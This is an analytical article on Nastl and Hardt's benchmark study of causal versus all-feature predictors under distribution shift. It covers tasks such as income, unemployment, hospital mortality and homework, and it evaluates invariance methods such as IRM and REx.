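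Nastl and Hardt ran several checks on whether their conclusions depend on particular labels. One check covers the possibility that a feature was wrongly labelled causal. They removed one causal feature at a time, retrained the models on the remaining causal features, and compared the result with the predictor that uses all features. The diabetes task has four causal features, so it has four such tests, each using three features. Across all tasks, only one reduced set, in the homework task, had higher out-of-domain accuracy than all features.

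In case the arguably causal list wrongly omits a cause, they also tested adding each of the remaining columns to it, one at a time. For diabetes they ran seven of these tests, apparently one for every remaining column except the survey year. Predictors using the enlarged sets had similar or better out-of-domain accuracy. They ran this check on 11 of the 16 tasks, leaving out, among others, the two intensive-care tasks, which have thousands of columns.

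Together, the removals and additions make 192 altered feature sets, on which Nastl and Hardt trained 170,200 models. These tests make it unlikely that one wrong label produced the overall result. If a single feature wrongly labelled as causal had kept a causal predictor from performing better, removing that feature should have shown this.

For diabetes, however, the removal tests were almost certain to give this result. A model with four weak columns already does little better than a constant guess, and removing one leaves it with less information. A more worrying error would be the omission of an important cause from the strict list, but neither check adds a column to that list. BMI and the other 12 candidates are added only all at once, in the arguably causal set.

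The broadest check does not rely on labels at all. For each of 14 tasks, Nastl and Hardt drew 500 random subsets of the columns. They trained four kinds of model on each subset, with 10 trials per model instead of the usual 50:

14 tasks × 500 subsets × 4 models × 10 trials = 280,000 models.

The four models with the highest average out-of-domain accuracy across tasks were XGBoost and LightGBM, which build boosted decision trees, and FT-Transformer and SAINT, which are neural networks for tables. The check excluded the two intensive-care tasks because 500 subsets would be a tiny fraction of the possible selections from 7,491 columns. No subset significantly beat the full feature set, except for some in the homework task.

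How much this excludes depends on the number of columns. The childhood-lead table has seven columns and 127 non-empty subsets, so 500 draws should cover nearly all of them. The diabetes table has 25 columns and about 33.6 million subsets. If a share s of these beat the full set, the chance that 500 independent random draws would miss them all is (1 − s)^500, which falls below 5% once s exceeds about 0.6%. Subsets that beat the full set are therefore probably rare, but there could still be about 200,000 of them.

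Random draws also rarely produce the subsets a causal theorist would choose. If every subset is equally likely, each column has an even chance of being included, so only one subset in 64, or about eight of the 500 drawn, leaves out all six anti-causal columns. A subset with four columns or fewer would turn up about once in 2,200 draws. The check is therefore good evidence that no large family of subsets generalizes better, but weak evidence about any particular small family.

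Several labels could also be wrong at once. The labels for insurance, cholesterol checks and marital status are all debatable in the diabetes task, and the one-at-a-time tests never change them together. No check of this kind can account for a cause that the table does not record. Age is not among the 25 columns, so it is missing from all 500 random selections as well as the three original feature sets.

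### Is the comparison only about the number of features?

A sceptic could object that the study compares small feature sets with large ones. For diabetes, the causal predictor uses four columns and the all-feature predictor uses 25. A model with more columns generally has more information, so it might predict better in any domain, whether or not the columns are causes. On this view, the result shows that more information helps but doesn't test whether causal knowledge does.

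One reply is that the arguably causal set for diabetes still contains plenty of information, with 17 of the 25 columns, including BMI, income, diet and exercise. Yet the arguably causal sets did not detectably beat the full sets in diabetes or in any other task. If non-causal columns did much harm in new domains, leaving them out of a large set should have helped in at least one task.

The reply convincingly answers the practical question. Someone who follows the advice to use only causes will usually end up with fewer columns and lose information as a result. The study detected no gain in out-of-domain accuracy to compensate for that loss, even with the generous list.

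It is less convincing as a test of the theory. Most of the 13 added columns may be partly effects of diabetes (BMI, for example, rises when insulin causes weight gain), and the invariance argument does not apply to such columns. The strict set avoids this problem but leaves out too many causes. Neither set matches the one the theory describes, and no selection from this table could, because age is missing.

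A fairer test of causal status would hold the number of columns fixed. For diabetes, one could rank the four causal features among all 12,650 possible sets of four columns by out-of-domain accuracy and by the stability of their predicted probabilities. The random subsets do not provide this comparison, since 500 uniform draws would be unlikely to include even one set of four.

Evidence on which extra columns help also suggests that a column's information matters more than whether it is causal. Nastl and Hardt removed anti-causal and other non-causal columns from the full set one at a time and looked for significant drops in out-of-domain accuracy. State of residence mattered for predicting hypertension, perhaps because it reflects social and economic conditions. Voting predictions relied on opinions on subjects such as abortion and gun control, which Nastl and Hardt suggest may identify groups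 with a stronger or weaker sense of civic duty. For sepsis, the hospital mattered, since hospitals serve patients with different risks. In each explanation, a non-causal column carries information about causes missing from the table.

This would also explain why the labels seem to matter so little. In tables that omit major causes, a column can be useful because of what it indicates about the missing ones, whether it causes the target or is caused by it. Whether it helps in a new domain then depends on whether it indicates the same things there. State and hospital seem to have been consistent enough to help, but a different split could break the link, for example by including a hospital only in the test data.

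## Income and unemployment in the census: predictors that are effects of the target

Effects of the target can also make up for missing causes, but the process that produces them may differ between domains. Godon, Bauvin and colleagues (2023) describe this problem with a causal graph in *Invariant Causal Set Covering Machines*. If the target and the domain both influence a column, the target generally depends on the domain among people with the same value in that column, even if the domain doesn't directly influence the target.

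The income and unemployment tasks both use the American Community Survey, and each has three anti-causal columns, which are predictors that are effects of the target. One of these in the income task is coverage by Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people with low incomes or disabilities. Massachusetts opens Medicaid to more low-paid adults than Texas does, so not having it is stronger evidence of a good income in Massachusetts. A model trained in one state may therefore predict income less accurately in the other.

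### What the two tasks contain

The income task is to predict whether an employed adult earns more than $56,000, with New England as the test domain. The four causal columns are age, sex, race and place of birth. The 11 columns that are only arguably causal include education, occupation, weeks worked and usual weekly hours.

Weekly working hours directly affect annual pay. At $25 an hour for 52 weeks, someone who works 40 hours a week earns $52,000, and someone who works 45 earns $58,500. Nastl and Hardt reason that income may also affect hours, because people with income from other sources, such as investments, can choose to work less. The strict list therefore leaves out hours.

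In the unemployment task, the test domain is people without a high-school diploma. The 11 causal columns are age, sex, race, ancestry, place of birth, whether the person was born in the country, and five measures of disability. Education is not among the 26 columns because it defines the domains. Education presumably affects the risk of unemployment, so this split changes a cause that none of the models can use. The diabetes split is similar, with race as the unavailable cause.

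| Task | Anti-causal column | Reason for the label |
|---|---|---|
| Income | Health insurance bought directly from an insurer | Regular payments require a certain income |
| Income | Medicaid or similar public assistance | Eligibility depends on a low income |
| Income | Looking for work | A low income may force a person to seek a job |
| Unemployment | Weeks worked in the past 12 months | Unemployment lasts about 15 to 25 weeks on average, which reduces the time worked |
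| Unemployment | Usual weekly hours in the past 12 months | As above |
| Unemployment | Worked last week | As above |

Whether a predictor is a cause or an effect depends on the target. Weeks and hours worked, for example, are arguably causes of income but effects of unemployment.

Some columns are more clearly effects of the target than others. Under the standard American definition, anyone who did paid work in the survey's reference week counts as employed, so "worked last week" is closer to part of the definition of unemployment than to an effect of it. Most weeks in the past year came before the person's current status, so that status cannot have changed how many of those weeks they worked. A spell of unemployment that began months ago explains both the weeks without work and the current status. Some people also qualify for Medicaid through a disability that may have lowered their income,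 so their coverage and low income may share a cause.

### Weak alone, useful in combination

Nastl and Hardt tested anti-causal columns in all five tasks that have them. In domain, models trained on these columns alone did not differ significantly from the constant predictor in any of the tasks. Out of domain, they did extremely badly in two. Yet adding the anti-causal columns to the causal or arguably causal ones improved out-of-domain accuracy in all five tasks, a result Nastl and Hardt call "astounding".

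The arithmetic of odds makes the combination less surprising. The odds of an outcome are its probability divided by the probability that it does not occur, so the 50% threshold for predicting "yes" corresponds to odds of 1.

Suppose that 20% of people have the outcome, which gives odds of 0.25. A clue that is three times as common among people with the outcome raises the odds to 0.75, or a probability of 43%. The best prediction is still "no". If a second clue is equally strong, and independent of the first among people with the outcome and among those without it, the two together give

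0.25 × 3 × 3 = 2.25,

or a probability of 69%, and the prediction changes to "yes". A model with only one of the clues would output "no" for everyone and match the constant predictor exactly, even though the clue is informative.

A predictor can also seem useless because it indicates the label that is already more common. Suppose that 30% of employed adults in the training divisions earn more than $56,000, which roughly fits the plotted accuracies, and that Medicaid coverage is a tenth as common among them as among other workers. Coverage then lowers the odds of a high income from 0.43 to 0.043, but the model would predict "no" without it. For a 50-year-old manager whose other answers put the odds at 2, coverage lowers them to 0.2 and reverses the prediction. Medicaid coverage and looking for work both indicate a low income, so they are mainly useful when a model would otherwise predict "yes".

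The unemployment task requires much stronger clues. The plotted accuracies suggest that about 3.4% of people in the training domain are unemployed, which gives odds of 0.035. Clues must multiply these odds by more than 28 to change a prediction. Even "did not work last week" could fall short if the table includes many people outside the labour force, such as students and full-time carers. They also did not work that week, but they do not count as unemployed.

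### How a harmless model can fail in a new domain

The very poor results in two tasks need a different explanation. A model that matches the constant predictor's accuracy in domain can still do much worse in a new domain, because the two need not output the same labels. Suppose 1% of the training rows share a pattern of answers, and 52% of these rows are positive. A model that outputs "yes" for these rows and "no" for the rest is only 0.04 percentage points more accurate than a constant "no". If the pattern covers 30% of the rows in the new domain, and only 20% of those are positive, the same model is 18 points less accurate than the constant "no".

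A simpler possibility is that the model predicts nearly the same label for everyone and that label becomes much less common in the test data. This may have happened in the poverty task, where the models train on citizens and are tested on non-citizens. Nastl and Hardt list a label shift of 0.0751 for this task. If this is the square of the constant predictor's gap, as in several other tasks, the share of people above the income line differs by about 27 points between the two groups. A model that placed almost everyone above the line could lose that much accuracy among non-citizens without relying on any misleading effect.

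Unemployment is evidently not one of the two failures, since its plot includes the anti-causal set and out-of-domain accuracy ranges only from about 95% to 96%. The five failures to beat the constant predictor are therefore better evidence that a few columns predict little on their own than that the effects themselves are unstable.

The improvement in all five tasks also needs some qualification. Nastl and Hardt label the combined set for unemployment as causal plus anti-causal in the main plot, but their appendix describes the combined sets as arguably causal plus anti-causal. The difference is large:

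| Task | Causal plus anti-causal | Arguably causal plus anti-causal | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 7 | 18 | 23 |
| Unemployment | 14 | 24 | 26 |
| Diabetes | 10 | 23 | 25 |
| Hypertension | 7 | 16 | 18 |
| Poverty | 21 | 49 | 54 |

If the combined sets were the larger ones, they contained nearly every column in four of the five tasks, so their success adds little to the main comparison. Adding anti-causal columns to the short causal lists would be a more distinct test, but it would still not separate the benefit of including effects of the target from the benefit of having more columns. Nastl and Hardt do not specify how many of the five improvements exceeded the error bars.

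### Why effects may survive a change of population

An effect of the target can compensate for missing causes because it reflects the target regardless of what caused it. Someone may be out of work because a factory closed, an employer wanted a diploma, or they had an illness that the survey did not record. Weeks worked will tend to be low in each case, while the causal columns reflect only the risks they measure.

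Including effects as predictors helps most when missing causes make the outcome more common in the new domain. Suppose a model without effects has learned odds of 0.7 for a group whose true odds in the new domain are 1.4. The model outputs "no" for the whole group and is wrong about most of its members. Adding an effect that multiplies the odds by 5 when present and by 0.2 when absent changes the model's odds to 3.5 or 0.14, so it outputs "yes" for members with the effect and "no" for the rest.

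| | Odds in the model | True odds in the new domain | Best prediction under both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the effect | 0.7 | 1.4 | None: "no" in the model, "yes" in truth |
| Effect present | 3.5 | 7.0 | "Yes" |
| Effect absent | 0.14 | 0.28 | "No" |

The model still underestimates the odds by half, but this no longer changes any prediction. A strong effect moves people's predicted odds so far from the threshold that an error in the overall level rarely moves them across it.

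The effect's link to the target can also change somewhat before the effect becomes a harmful predictor. Medicaid rules differ between states, so the Medicaid column is open to the shift that Godon and colleagues describe. But the $56,000 threshold is far above the income limit that most states set for a single adult, so coverage indicates an income below the threshold almost everywhere, although the strength of the evidence varies. In the worked example with column S, this corresponds to q falling in the new domain but staying above the break-even point of 0.75.

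New England also seems to differ from the other divisions mainly in ways that leave such clues predictive. The listed label shift for income, 0.0060, would correspond to a change of about 7.7 points in the share of high earners. But nothing in this split resembles the coloured digits, where the relationship between colour and label reversed.

### Columns that are neither causes nor effects

In their removal tests, Nastl and Hardt found that five columns with no obvious causal role mattered for predicting income in the new domain: the person's relationship to the *reference person* (the household member whose relationship to everyone else the survey records), marital status, survey year, insurance through an employer or union, and Medicare, the public insurance for people over 65 and some people with disabilities.

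The researchers offer an explanation for each predictor but did not test these explanations. The relationship column distinguishes living arrangements, such as multigenerational families and groups of roommates, which may have a similar link to income in every region. They suggest that marital status is tied to social and economic position, and that the survey year reflects the state of the economy. In their view, employer insurance and Medicare do not depend directly on income but give some information about a person's economic and social environment.

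The conjecture about employer insurance is plausible, since well-paid full-time jobs are more likely to include it. One causal discovery algorithm even selected it as a cause of income. Classifying marital status as non-causal is harder to justify. Nastl and Hardt report finding no research that links it causally to income, but economists have long debated whether marriage raises men's wages. Under the study's rules, a plausible but uncertain influence would make marital status arguably causal, which is how Nastl and Hardt classify it for unemployment.

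Moving marital status to the arguably causal set would narrow the difference between that set and the full one. It would not help the strict causal set, which still could not include marital status.

Removing one column at a time can also hide the importance of columns that overlap. A model without "worked last week" can still use weeks and hours worked, so a small drop would not prove that information about recent work is unimportant. For the unemployment task, Nastl and Hardt discuss no significant drops from removing non-causal columns, which are only survey year and relationship to the reference person. Measuring how much the effects of unemployment contribute would require removing all three anti-causal columns together, which is roughly the comparison between the full and arguably causal sets.

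### Forecasting an outcome or recording it

All these comparisons assume that a user has every column when making a prediction. Whether that is realistic depends on timing. In *Is Your Model Predicting the Past?*, Hardt and Kim (2023) distinguish models that predict an individual's future from models that repeat patterns that predate the individual. Their framework requires the outcome to come after the features, and they caution that the timing is unclear in many datasets.

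*Backward baselines* (2022), the first version of the work, introduced tests of the same name that examine how much of a model's success background variables alone could explain. The four causal features for income are almost entirely background variables, since sex, race and place of birth are settled long before a person's current job. The causal predictor for income is therefore close to a backward baseline. It can reproduce differences in earnings between demographic groups, but it has no information about what an individual does for a living.

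The two census tasks do not meet the timing requirement because the features and the target come from the same questionnaire. Income covers the past 12 months, whereas Medicaid coverage refers to the time of the interview, so the supposed predictor is more recent than most of the income it is meant to predict. A model trained on these rows learns to predict one answer from the other answers on the form.

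A statistical agency may want to estimate income for people who skipped that question but answered the ones about insurance and working hours. These anti-causal columns would be available as predictors, and the results from New England are relevant to this use.

A job centre that wants to predict which employed people will lose their jobs next month cannot know whether they will work in the week it is predicting. If it enters last week's answer instead, the value will be "yes" for nearly everyone. That answer rules out unemployment in the training data, so the model would assign almost no risk to anyone and the forecast would be useless, even though the same column improved accuracy in the benchmark.

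The same limit applies to any true effect, because an effect cannot occur before its cause and so cannot be used to forecast it. Effects can still help detect something that has already happened but is not on record, such as an undiagnosed disease. For example, high blood pressure may help find existing cases of diabetes, even when diabetes caused it.

Poverty is the exception among the five tasks, because its features come from an earlier wave of interviews than its target. Adding the columns labelled anti-causal improved out-of-domain accuracy there too. Because these columns were recorded before the target, a user could have known their values in advance, but they are also not true effects of the target. The result supports using earlier signs of hardship to predict later hardship, but does not show that effects of the target can be used to forecast it.

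Testing a model in another region does not expose this problem, because the columns in the New England rows have the same timing relative to the outcome as those in the training rows. A suitable test would train and evaluate the model on column values recorded before the outcome. The American Community Survey is poorly suited to this because it draws a new sample each year, whereas a panel such as SIPP interviews the same people repeatedly.

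## Hospital deaths and online homework: the two exceptions

Causal predictors have no advantage in a new domain overall, and the income and unemployment tasks fit this pattern, but two other tasks do not. For hospital mortality, the causal predictor lost less accuracy than the all-feature predictor. In the ASSISTments homework task, some models did better in new schools when one column was removed, but that column was a cause of the target.

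### Five columns against 7,491

The intensive-care records for the mortality task come from a single hospital in Boston, and the test domain consists of Medicare patients.

The five causal features are age, gender, ethnicity, and height and weight on entering intensive care. Nastl and Hardt include gender and ethnicity because research links them to deaths in hospital, possibly through differences in care. They include height and weight because of the "obesity paradox", the finding that severely obese patients on medical wards die less often than patients of normal weight. The full table covers 104 kinds of measurement, from heart rate to liver enzymes. An intensive-care practitioner chose the most important routine ones for the arguably causal set. These measurements are proxies for a patient's health, but they also guide treatment and so affect the risk of death.

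The five causal features describe who the patient is but contain little information about how ill they are. As in the diabetes task, probably no sizeable group defined by these features has a risk of death above 50%, so the model predicts survival for almost everyone. Most Medicare patients are also older than most training patients, and the model has few examples from which to learn the risk at their age.

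The constant predictor, which always predicts survival, loses 3.85 points of accuracy in this task because deaths are more common among Medicare patients. Death rates of about 9% in the training domain and 13% in the test domain would roughly fit this loss and the plotted accuracies. The table compares the constant predictor with a hypothetical model that correctly identifies 45% of deaths and 99.5% of survivors in the training domain, and 25% of deaths and 98.5% of survivors in the test domain.

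| | Constant predictor | Invented model |
|---|---|---|
| In-domain accuracy | 91.0% | 94.6% |
| Out-of-domain accuracy | 87.0% | 88.9% |
| Shift gap | −4.0 points | −5.7 points |
| In-domain balanced accuracy | 50.0% | 72.3% |
| Out-of-domain balanced accuracy | 50.0% | 61.8% |
| Balanced shift gap | 0 | −10.5 points |

The invented model gets much worse at finding deaths, which should worry a hospital. But it still identifies a quarter of the Medicare patients who die, while the constant predictor identifies none. The constant predictor has the smaller loss because it could never detect deaths. The real causal predictor got its smaller shift gap in the same way, by predicting the majority label.

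Even this win may be within the margin of error. If about half of the 23,944 patients are on Medicare, the in-domain test set has only about 1,200 patients. At 91% accuracy, that sample size alone gives a margin of about 1.6 points, and the shift gap has a margin of about 1.7.

### What balanced accuracy adds

A model that always makes the same guess gets a balanced accuracy of 50%, which makes it easy to spot. Nastl and Hardt don't report the number of tasks or the scores in the text for their check with this measure, but the scales of their plots show roughly how much the best models learned.

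| Approximate top of the plotted scale, out of domain | Tasks |
|---|---|
| 80% | Income, unemployment, voting, College Scorecard, poverty |
| 70% | Food stamps, public coverage, utilization |
| 60–65% | Hypertension, readmission, length of intensive-care stay, hospital mortality, sepsis, ASSISTments |
| 52–56% | Diabetes, childhood lead |

The comparison is most informative in the first two rows, where at least one feature set supported useful predictions. Plain accuracy can hide differences in performance. For unemployment, all the plotted out-of-domain accuracies lie within about one percentage point of each other, but balanced accuracy ranges widely.

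Even with balanced accuracy, the shift gap is an unsafe measure of robustness. The constant predictor scores 50% everywhere, so its balanced gap is always zero. In the table of death predictions, switching to balanced accuracy increases the constant predictor's advantage on the gap from 1.7 points to 10.5.

Balanced accuracy can also miss useful information, because it still depends on which label the model outputs. Suppose a causal predictor gives an 85-year-old a 20% risk of dying and a 30-year-old a 3% risk, and so predicts survival for both. If it predicts survival for every patient, its balanced accuracy is 50%, even if it ranks patients sensibly by age. Measuring how often the model assigns a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived would be a better check. It would show whether the five causal features carry a weak but stable signal that both kinds of accuracy miss.

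### The homework task and its missing column

In the ASSISTments task, the models predict whether a student's first answer to a problem is correct. In-domain accuracy reaches roughly 90%, but out-of-domain accuracy, measured at new schools, is only about 50% to 65%.

In this task, every random subset that beat the full set lacked the column that identifies the skill a problem tests, such as rounding, and so did the one reduced causal set that beat the full set. The scale on the plot of this task's removal tests extends to about 75%, so the gain was probably substantial.

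Coincidence is unlikely to explain this. The table has 15 columns, and a random subset omits any given column about half the time. If ten subsets had beaten the full set for unrelated reasons, the chance that all ten lacked the skill column would be about 1 in 1,000. The chance that all ten lacked the same column, whichever it was, would still be only about 1 in 70. The separate removal test also points to the skill column.

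The skill is almost certainly a cause of the answer, since some skills are harder than others. Nastl and Hardt therefore conclude that the exception does not favor causal predictors, because anyone who kept only causes would keep the harmful column. They note that the distribution of skills differs significantly between the training and test schools, but they call the result an "oddity" and leave it unexplained.

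Other labels in this task are more doubtful. The nine features labelled causal include the number of attempts a student made at the problem. A student who gets the first answer right has little reason to try again, so further attempts are usually an effect of a wrong first answer. Whether the student eventually asked for every hint may also be partly an effect. The first action is closer to part of the target's definition, because the tool marks an answer wrong if the student starts by asking for a hint. The causal predictor therefore probably relies on effects of the target, which would help explain its high in-domain accuracy. The result for the skill column does not depend on these labels, but the task is a poor test of a purely causal predictor.

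### How a true cause could do harm

One hypothesis is that the test schools set problems on skills that were rare or absent in the training data. Suppose there are three skills, and for each skill, students at every school have the same chance of answering a problem correctly.

| Skill | Correct first answers in every school | Share of training problems | Share of test problems |
|---|---|---|---|
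| Rounding | 80% | 45% | 15% |
| Algebra | 40% | 55% | 15% |
| Reading graphs | 80% | 0% | 70% |

A model with the skill column learns to predict "correct" for rounding and "wrong" for algebra, and it is right 69% of the time in the training schools. The training data has no graph problems. If the skills have numerical codes and the code for graphs is next to the one for algebra, a decision tree may predict "wrong" for both, and its accuracy in the test schools is then 35%. A model without the skill column predicts "correct" for every problem, because most training answers are correct. Its accuracy is 58% in the training schools and 74% in the test schools.

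The same mechanism produces the answers in every school here, so the invariance argument holds. But that argument concerns the true relationship between causes and target, and a trained model only estimates it. The estimate can be badly wrong for values of a cause that are absent from the training data, though it isn't always. If graph problems were as hard as algebra problems, the tree's prediction would have been good.

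Unfamiliar values cannot be the whole explanation, because they do not always cause harm. The food-stamp and voting tasks also test the models on states they have not seen, yet no random subset significantly beat the full set there. Perhaps the models relied less on the state than on other columns, whereas the skill may dominate homework predictions.

A second hypothesis is that the skill column partly identifies the school. If the training schools that set many rounding problems happen to have stronger students, a model will overestimate how easy rounding is. Student ability would be a hidden confounder, so the relationship between skill and correct answers could change at new schools, even for skills in the training data.

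Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations by grouping the test problems by how often their skill appears in the training data. If removing the column helps only with rare and absent skills, the first explanation is more likely, but if it helps equally with common skills, confounding by school is more likely. Replacing the codes with broad topics, such as fractions or geometry, would also show whether the information itself is harmful or only dividing it into such narrow skills.

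### Pneumonia patients with asthma

Nastl and Hardt name two clinical tasks in which causal methods might be useful. The first began with a 1997 project to predict deaths from pneumonia, using data on patients from 78 hospitals in 23 American states. The researchers wanted to identify low-risk patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. They assumed that patients with a very low risk of dying in hospital would also have a very low risk of dying at home.

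One of the models learned to predict a lower risk of dying from pneumonia for patients with a history of asthma. According to the talk abstract *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, doctors thought this was probably a true pattern in the data. Patients with asthma tend to notice breathing problems and seek care sooner. Doctors regard them as high-risk and treat them aggressively, often in intensive care. In slides for another talk, Caruana (2017), who worked on the original project, warned that using such a model to decide whom to admit could hurt patients with asthma.

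The example shows that a correlation can depend on a treatment policy, and that relying on it can become dangerous when the policy changes. But it does not show that keeping only causal features would help. Asthma causally affects the outcome, both through the lungs and through the treatment it prompts, so a selection of causal features would probably include it.

Suppose 20% of pneumonia patients with asthma would die at home and 5% would die in intensive care, while 10% of other patients would die in either place. If every patient with asthma in the data received intensive care, a model with the asthma column predicts a 5% risk for them. Without the column, it predicts slightly less than 10%. Both figures are far below the 20% risk these patients would face if sent home. No choice of columns can supply an estimate of that risk if the data contain no patients with asthma who were treated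 at home. Caruana notes that collecting such data would be unethical, which also makes it difficult to compare causal and all-feature predictors directly.

### A new record system

The second example uses the same intensive-care database as the mortality task. In *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records* (2019), Nestor and colleagues predicted death and length of stay. They obtained the year of each patient's care, which the public version of the database omits. In one test, they trained models on records from 2001 and 2002 and applied them to later years. The hospital changed its information system in 2008, which altered how staff recorded measurements. After that, models that used the raw columns became significantly less accurate. Performance held up well when they first grouped different measurements of the same bodily quantity, using categories defined by clinical experts.

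Grouping could help if, for example, the old system stores heart rate under one code and the new system under another. After 2008, the first column is empty, and a model trained on the raw columns has never learned to use the second. A combined heart-rate column is filled in both periods.

Nastl and Hardt suggest that the result may support causal modelling if the expert groups reflect causal relationships. But grouping would work just as well for a symptom or any other non-causal measurement, as long as its link to the outcome stayed the same. The study compared two ways of representing the measurements and did not compare causes with all available columns. Defining the groups also took clinical expertise, and they were specific to this database, so another hospital's records would need new ones.

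The all-feature predictor in the mortality task already has some of this protection because its table includes combined measurements, such as one that covers several measures of carbon dioxide. A direct test would split the data at the 2008 change and train causal, arguably causal and all-feature predictors on both raw and grouped columns. A new record system should barely affect age and gender, so the strict causal predictor might again have the smallest drop while detecting hardly any deaths. Comparing the arguably causal and all-feature predictors after grouping would be more useful, since both use measurements of how ill the patient is.

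## Letting an algorithm find the causal or invariant part

Every causal predictor so far has relied on a list of causes drawn up by experts, and some of the entries are doubtful. Two families of algorithms can replace this list. Invariance methods train a model on several domains at once and favour relationships that hold in all of them. Causal discovery algorithms search the data for causes of the target, and a modeller then trains an ordinary model on the features they select. Nastl and Hardt tried both, and neither produced a better predictor than ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features.

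### Training a model to be invariant

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all training rows, whichever domain they come from. Invariant Risk Minimization (IRM), the method of Arjovsky and colleagues, aims for learned features on which the same linear classifier is the best one in every training domain. Let R_d be the average loss in domain d, let Φ be a model that turns a row into a score, and let w be a number that scales the score. The practical version of IRM solves

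$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_{d}\Big[R_d(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w}R_d(w\cdot\Phi)\big|_{w=1}\big\|^2\Big]$$

The gradient measures how much the loss in domain d would change if the scores were scaled slightly up or down. It is zero in every domain when rescaling the scores would not lower the loss in any of them. λ sets the weight of the penalty.

Risk Extrapolation (REx), which Krueger and colleagues proposed, penalises differences in loss between the m training domains:

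$$\min_{f}\ \sum_{d}R_d(f)+\beta\,\mathrm{Var}\{R_1(f),\dots,R_m(f)\}$$

The two columns from the worked example show how these penalties work. Suppose S, the effect of the target, matches the label for 90% of rows in one training domain and 80% in another, while X, the cause, matches it for 75% in both. A model that predicts from S should give odds of nine to one in the first domain and four to one in the second. No single scaling of its output is right for both, so IRM penalises the model.

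For REx, let the loss be the error rate. Following S gives errors of 10% and 20%, which add up to 0.30 and have a variance of 0.0025. Following X gives an error of 25% both times, so the sum is 0.50 and the variance is zero. REx therefore selects X once β exceeds 80.

REx can also penalise a causal predictor. In the covariate-shift example in the first section, the causal predictor's error was 22.5% in one domain and 36.5% in another, although P(Y | X) was the same in both. IRM would not penalise that predictor, because the same probabilities are correct in both domains.

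Nastl and Hardt tested these two methods and three others. The last column shows in how many of the eight tasks they could not distinguish a method's in-domain and out-of-domain accuracy from that of standard models trained on one of the hand-made causal selections.

| Method | Change to ordinary training | Tasks with no detectable difference |
|---|---|---|
| IRM | Penalises scores that some domain would rescale | 3 |
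| REx | Penalises differences in loss between domains | 4 |
| IB-IRM | Adds to IRM a limit on how much information the learned features carry | 2 |
| CausIRL | Penalises differences between domains in the distribution of the learned features | 5 |
| AND-Mask | Updates a weight only if enough training domains agree on the direction | 5 |

No method improved on standard models trained on the arguably causal features in any of the eight tasks with enough training domains: food stamps, income, unemployment, voting, College Scorecard, readmission and the two intensive-care tasks. The methods' accuracy was typically between the levels that standard models reached with the causal and the arguably causal features.

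Nastl and Hardt suggest that this similarity may arise either because the methods learned to rely on roughly the same information as the expert selections, or because they have low predictive power. Accuracy alone cannot distinguish between these explanations. For hospital mortality, the strict causal predictor outputs "survives" for almost everyone, so a model that had learned nothing would be about as accurate.

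A more direct check would be to change one column and see how much the predictions change. If an IRM model that predicts income really doesn't use the effects of income, switching a person's Medicaid answer should leave its prediction almost unchanged.

### How strong should the penalty be?

The penalty's weight, λ, matters a great deal, and in-domain data are a poor basis for choosing it. Nastl and Hardt let the search program try values of λ from 0.1 to 100,000 for IRM and REx, and kept the model with the highest in-domain validation accuracy. In the example with X and S, a model that relies on S scores 85% on the pooled validation rows and one that relies on X scores 75%, so this search would keep a λ small enough to let the model use S, which the penalty is meant to prevent.

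*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) argues that a method is incomplete until its designers specify how to choose such settings. One alternative it describes is to leave out each training domain in turn, train on the rest, and choose the setting with the best average accuracy on the omitted domains. The income task would allow this, since it has eight census divisions to train on.

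But this alternative also fails in the example. S scores 80% or 90% on whichever domain is left out, while X scores 75%. The danger of relying on S would show up only if S matched the label less than 75% of the time in some training domain. If the training domains differ mildly, their accuracies give a user no reason to choose a strong penalty, even if the next domain will differ sharply.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also ran the best-known comparison of these methods on images. Their test bed, DomainBed, initially contained seven image datasets and nine algorithms, including IRM and ordinary training. They tried 20 random settings of each algorithm per test domain and repeated the study three times, training 45,900 networks in total. When carefully implemented, ordinary training reached state-of-the-art accuracy across the datasets. On Office-Home, which contains pictures of everyday objects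 in four styles, it averaged 67.5%, compared with 65.5% for the best earlier result they cite. Some of that gain probably came from using larger networks and altered copies of the training images, which would help many methods.

The first version of DomainBed did not include REx. *A Causal Inspired Early-Branching Structure for Domain Generalization* (2024) later compared REx with ordinary training and IRM on images from the same four styles. Ordinary training averaged 60.6%, REx 59.5% and IRM 58.0%.

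In one respect, images are easier than tables for ordinary training. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that in all their datasets except the coloured digits, the domain changes the pictures but probably not the true relationship between picture and label. A chair is still a chair whether it is drawn or photographed. In a table, people who give the same answers can face different risks in different states. TableShift is a closer precedent, and there Gardner and colleagues also found no method that systematically beat ordinary training.

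### Newer results on tables

*When Shifts Happen*, a set of slides for a 2026 conference talk by Abbavaram, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, compares invariance methods on the feature sets of Nastl and Hardt. Abbavaram is the Reddy of Reddy and colleagues, whose simulation of hidden confounding appeared earlier. The table gives percentages, with shift gaps calculated from them.

| | Ordinary neural network | IRM | REx |
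|---|---|---|---|
| Out of domain, causal features | 69.70 | 61.21 | 56.62 |
| Out of domain, arguably causal features | 73.84 | 62.96 | 63.53 |
| Out of domain, all features | 73.29 | 64.89 | 63.06 |
| In domain, all features | 83.64 | 71.17 | 59.74 |
| Shift gap, all features | −10.35 | −6.28 | +3.32 |

REx is the most robust of the three by shift gap, but it is also the least accurate both in and out of domain. Out of domain, it trails the ordinary network by 10 points. IRM loses less accuracy than the ordinary network mainly because its in-domain accuracy was lower to begin with. These figures make it more likely that invariance methods have smaller gaps because they predict poorly than because they find the causes.

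The ordinary network and REx did about half a point better out of domain with the arguably causal features than with all features. The slides omit error bars and the tasks behind the figures, so these differences are too small to count as evidence for causal selection.

Abbavaram and colleagues attribute the weak results to hidden confounding. When an unrecorded variable has a different distribution in each domain, they argue, accuracy depends mostly on how informative the learned features are about the target within each domain. A penalty that removes information to make domains look alike can make the features less informative about the target. They found that predictors that could adapt to different values of the confounder outperformed invariance methods.

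*Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (Behnam and Wang, 2026) gives another reason. The right kind of invariance depends on the causal structure, and enforcing the wrong kind discards useful information. If the features are effects of the target, their distribution should be stable among rows with the same label. If they are causes, the target should be stable among rows with the same features. If a hidden variable influences the target and some features by separate routes, the learned features must have the same overall distribution everywhere.

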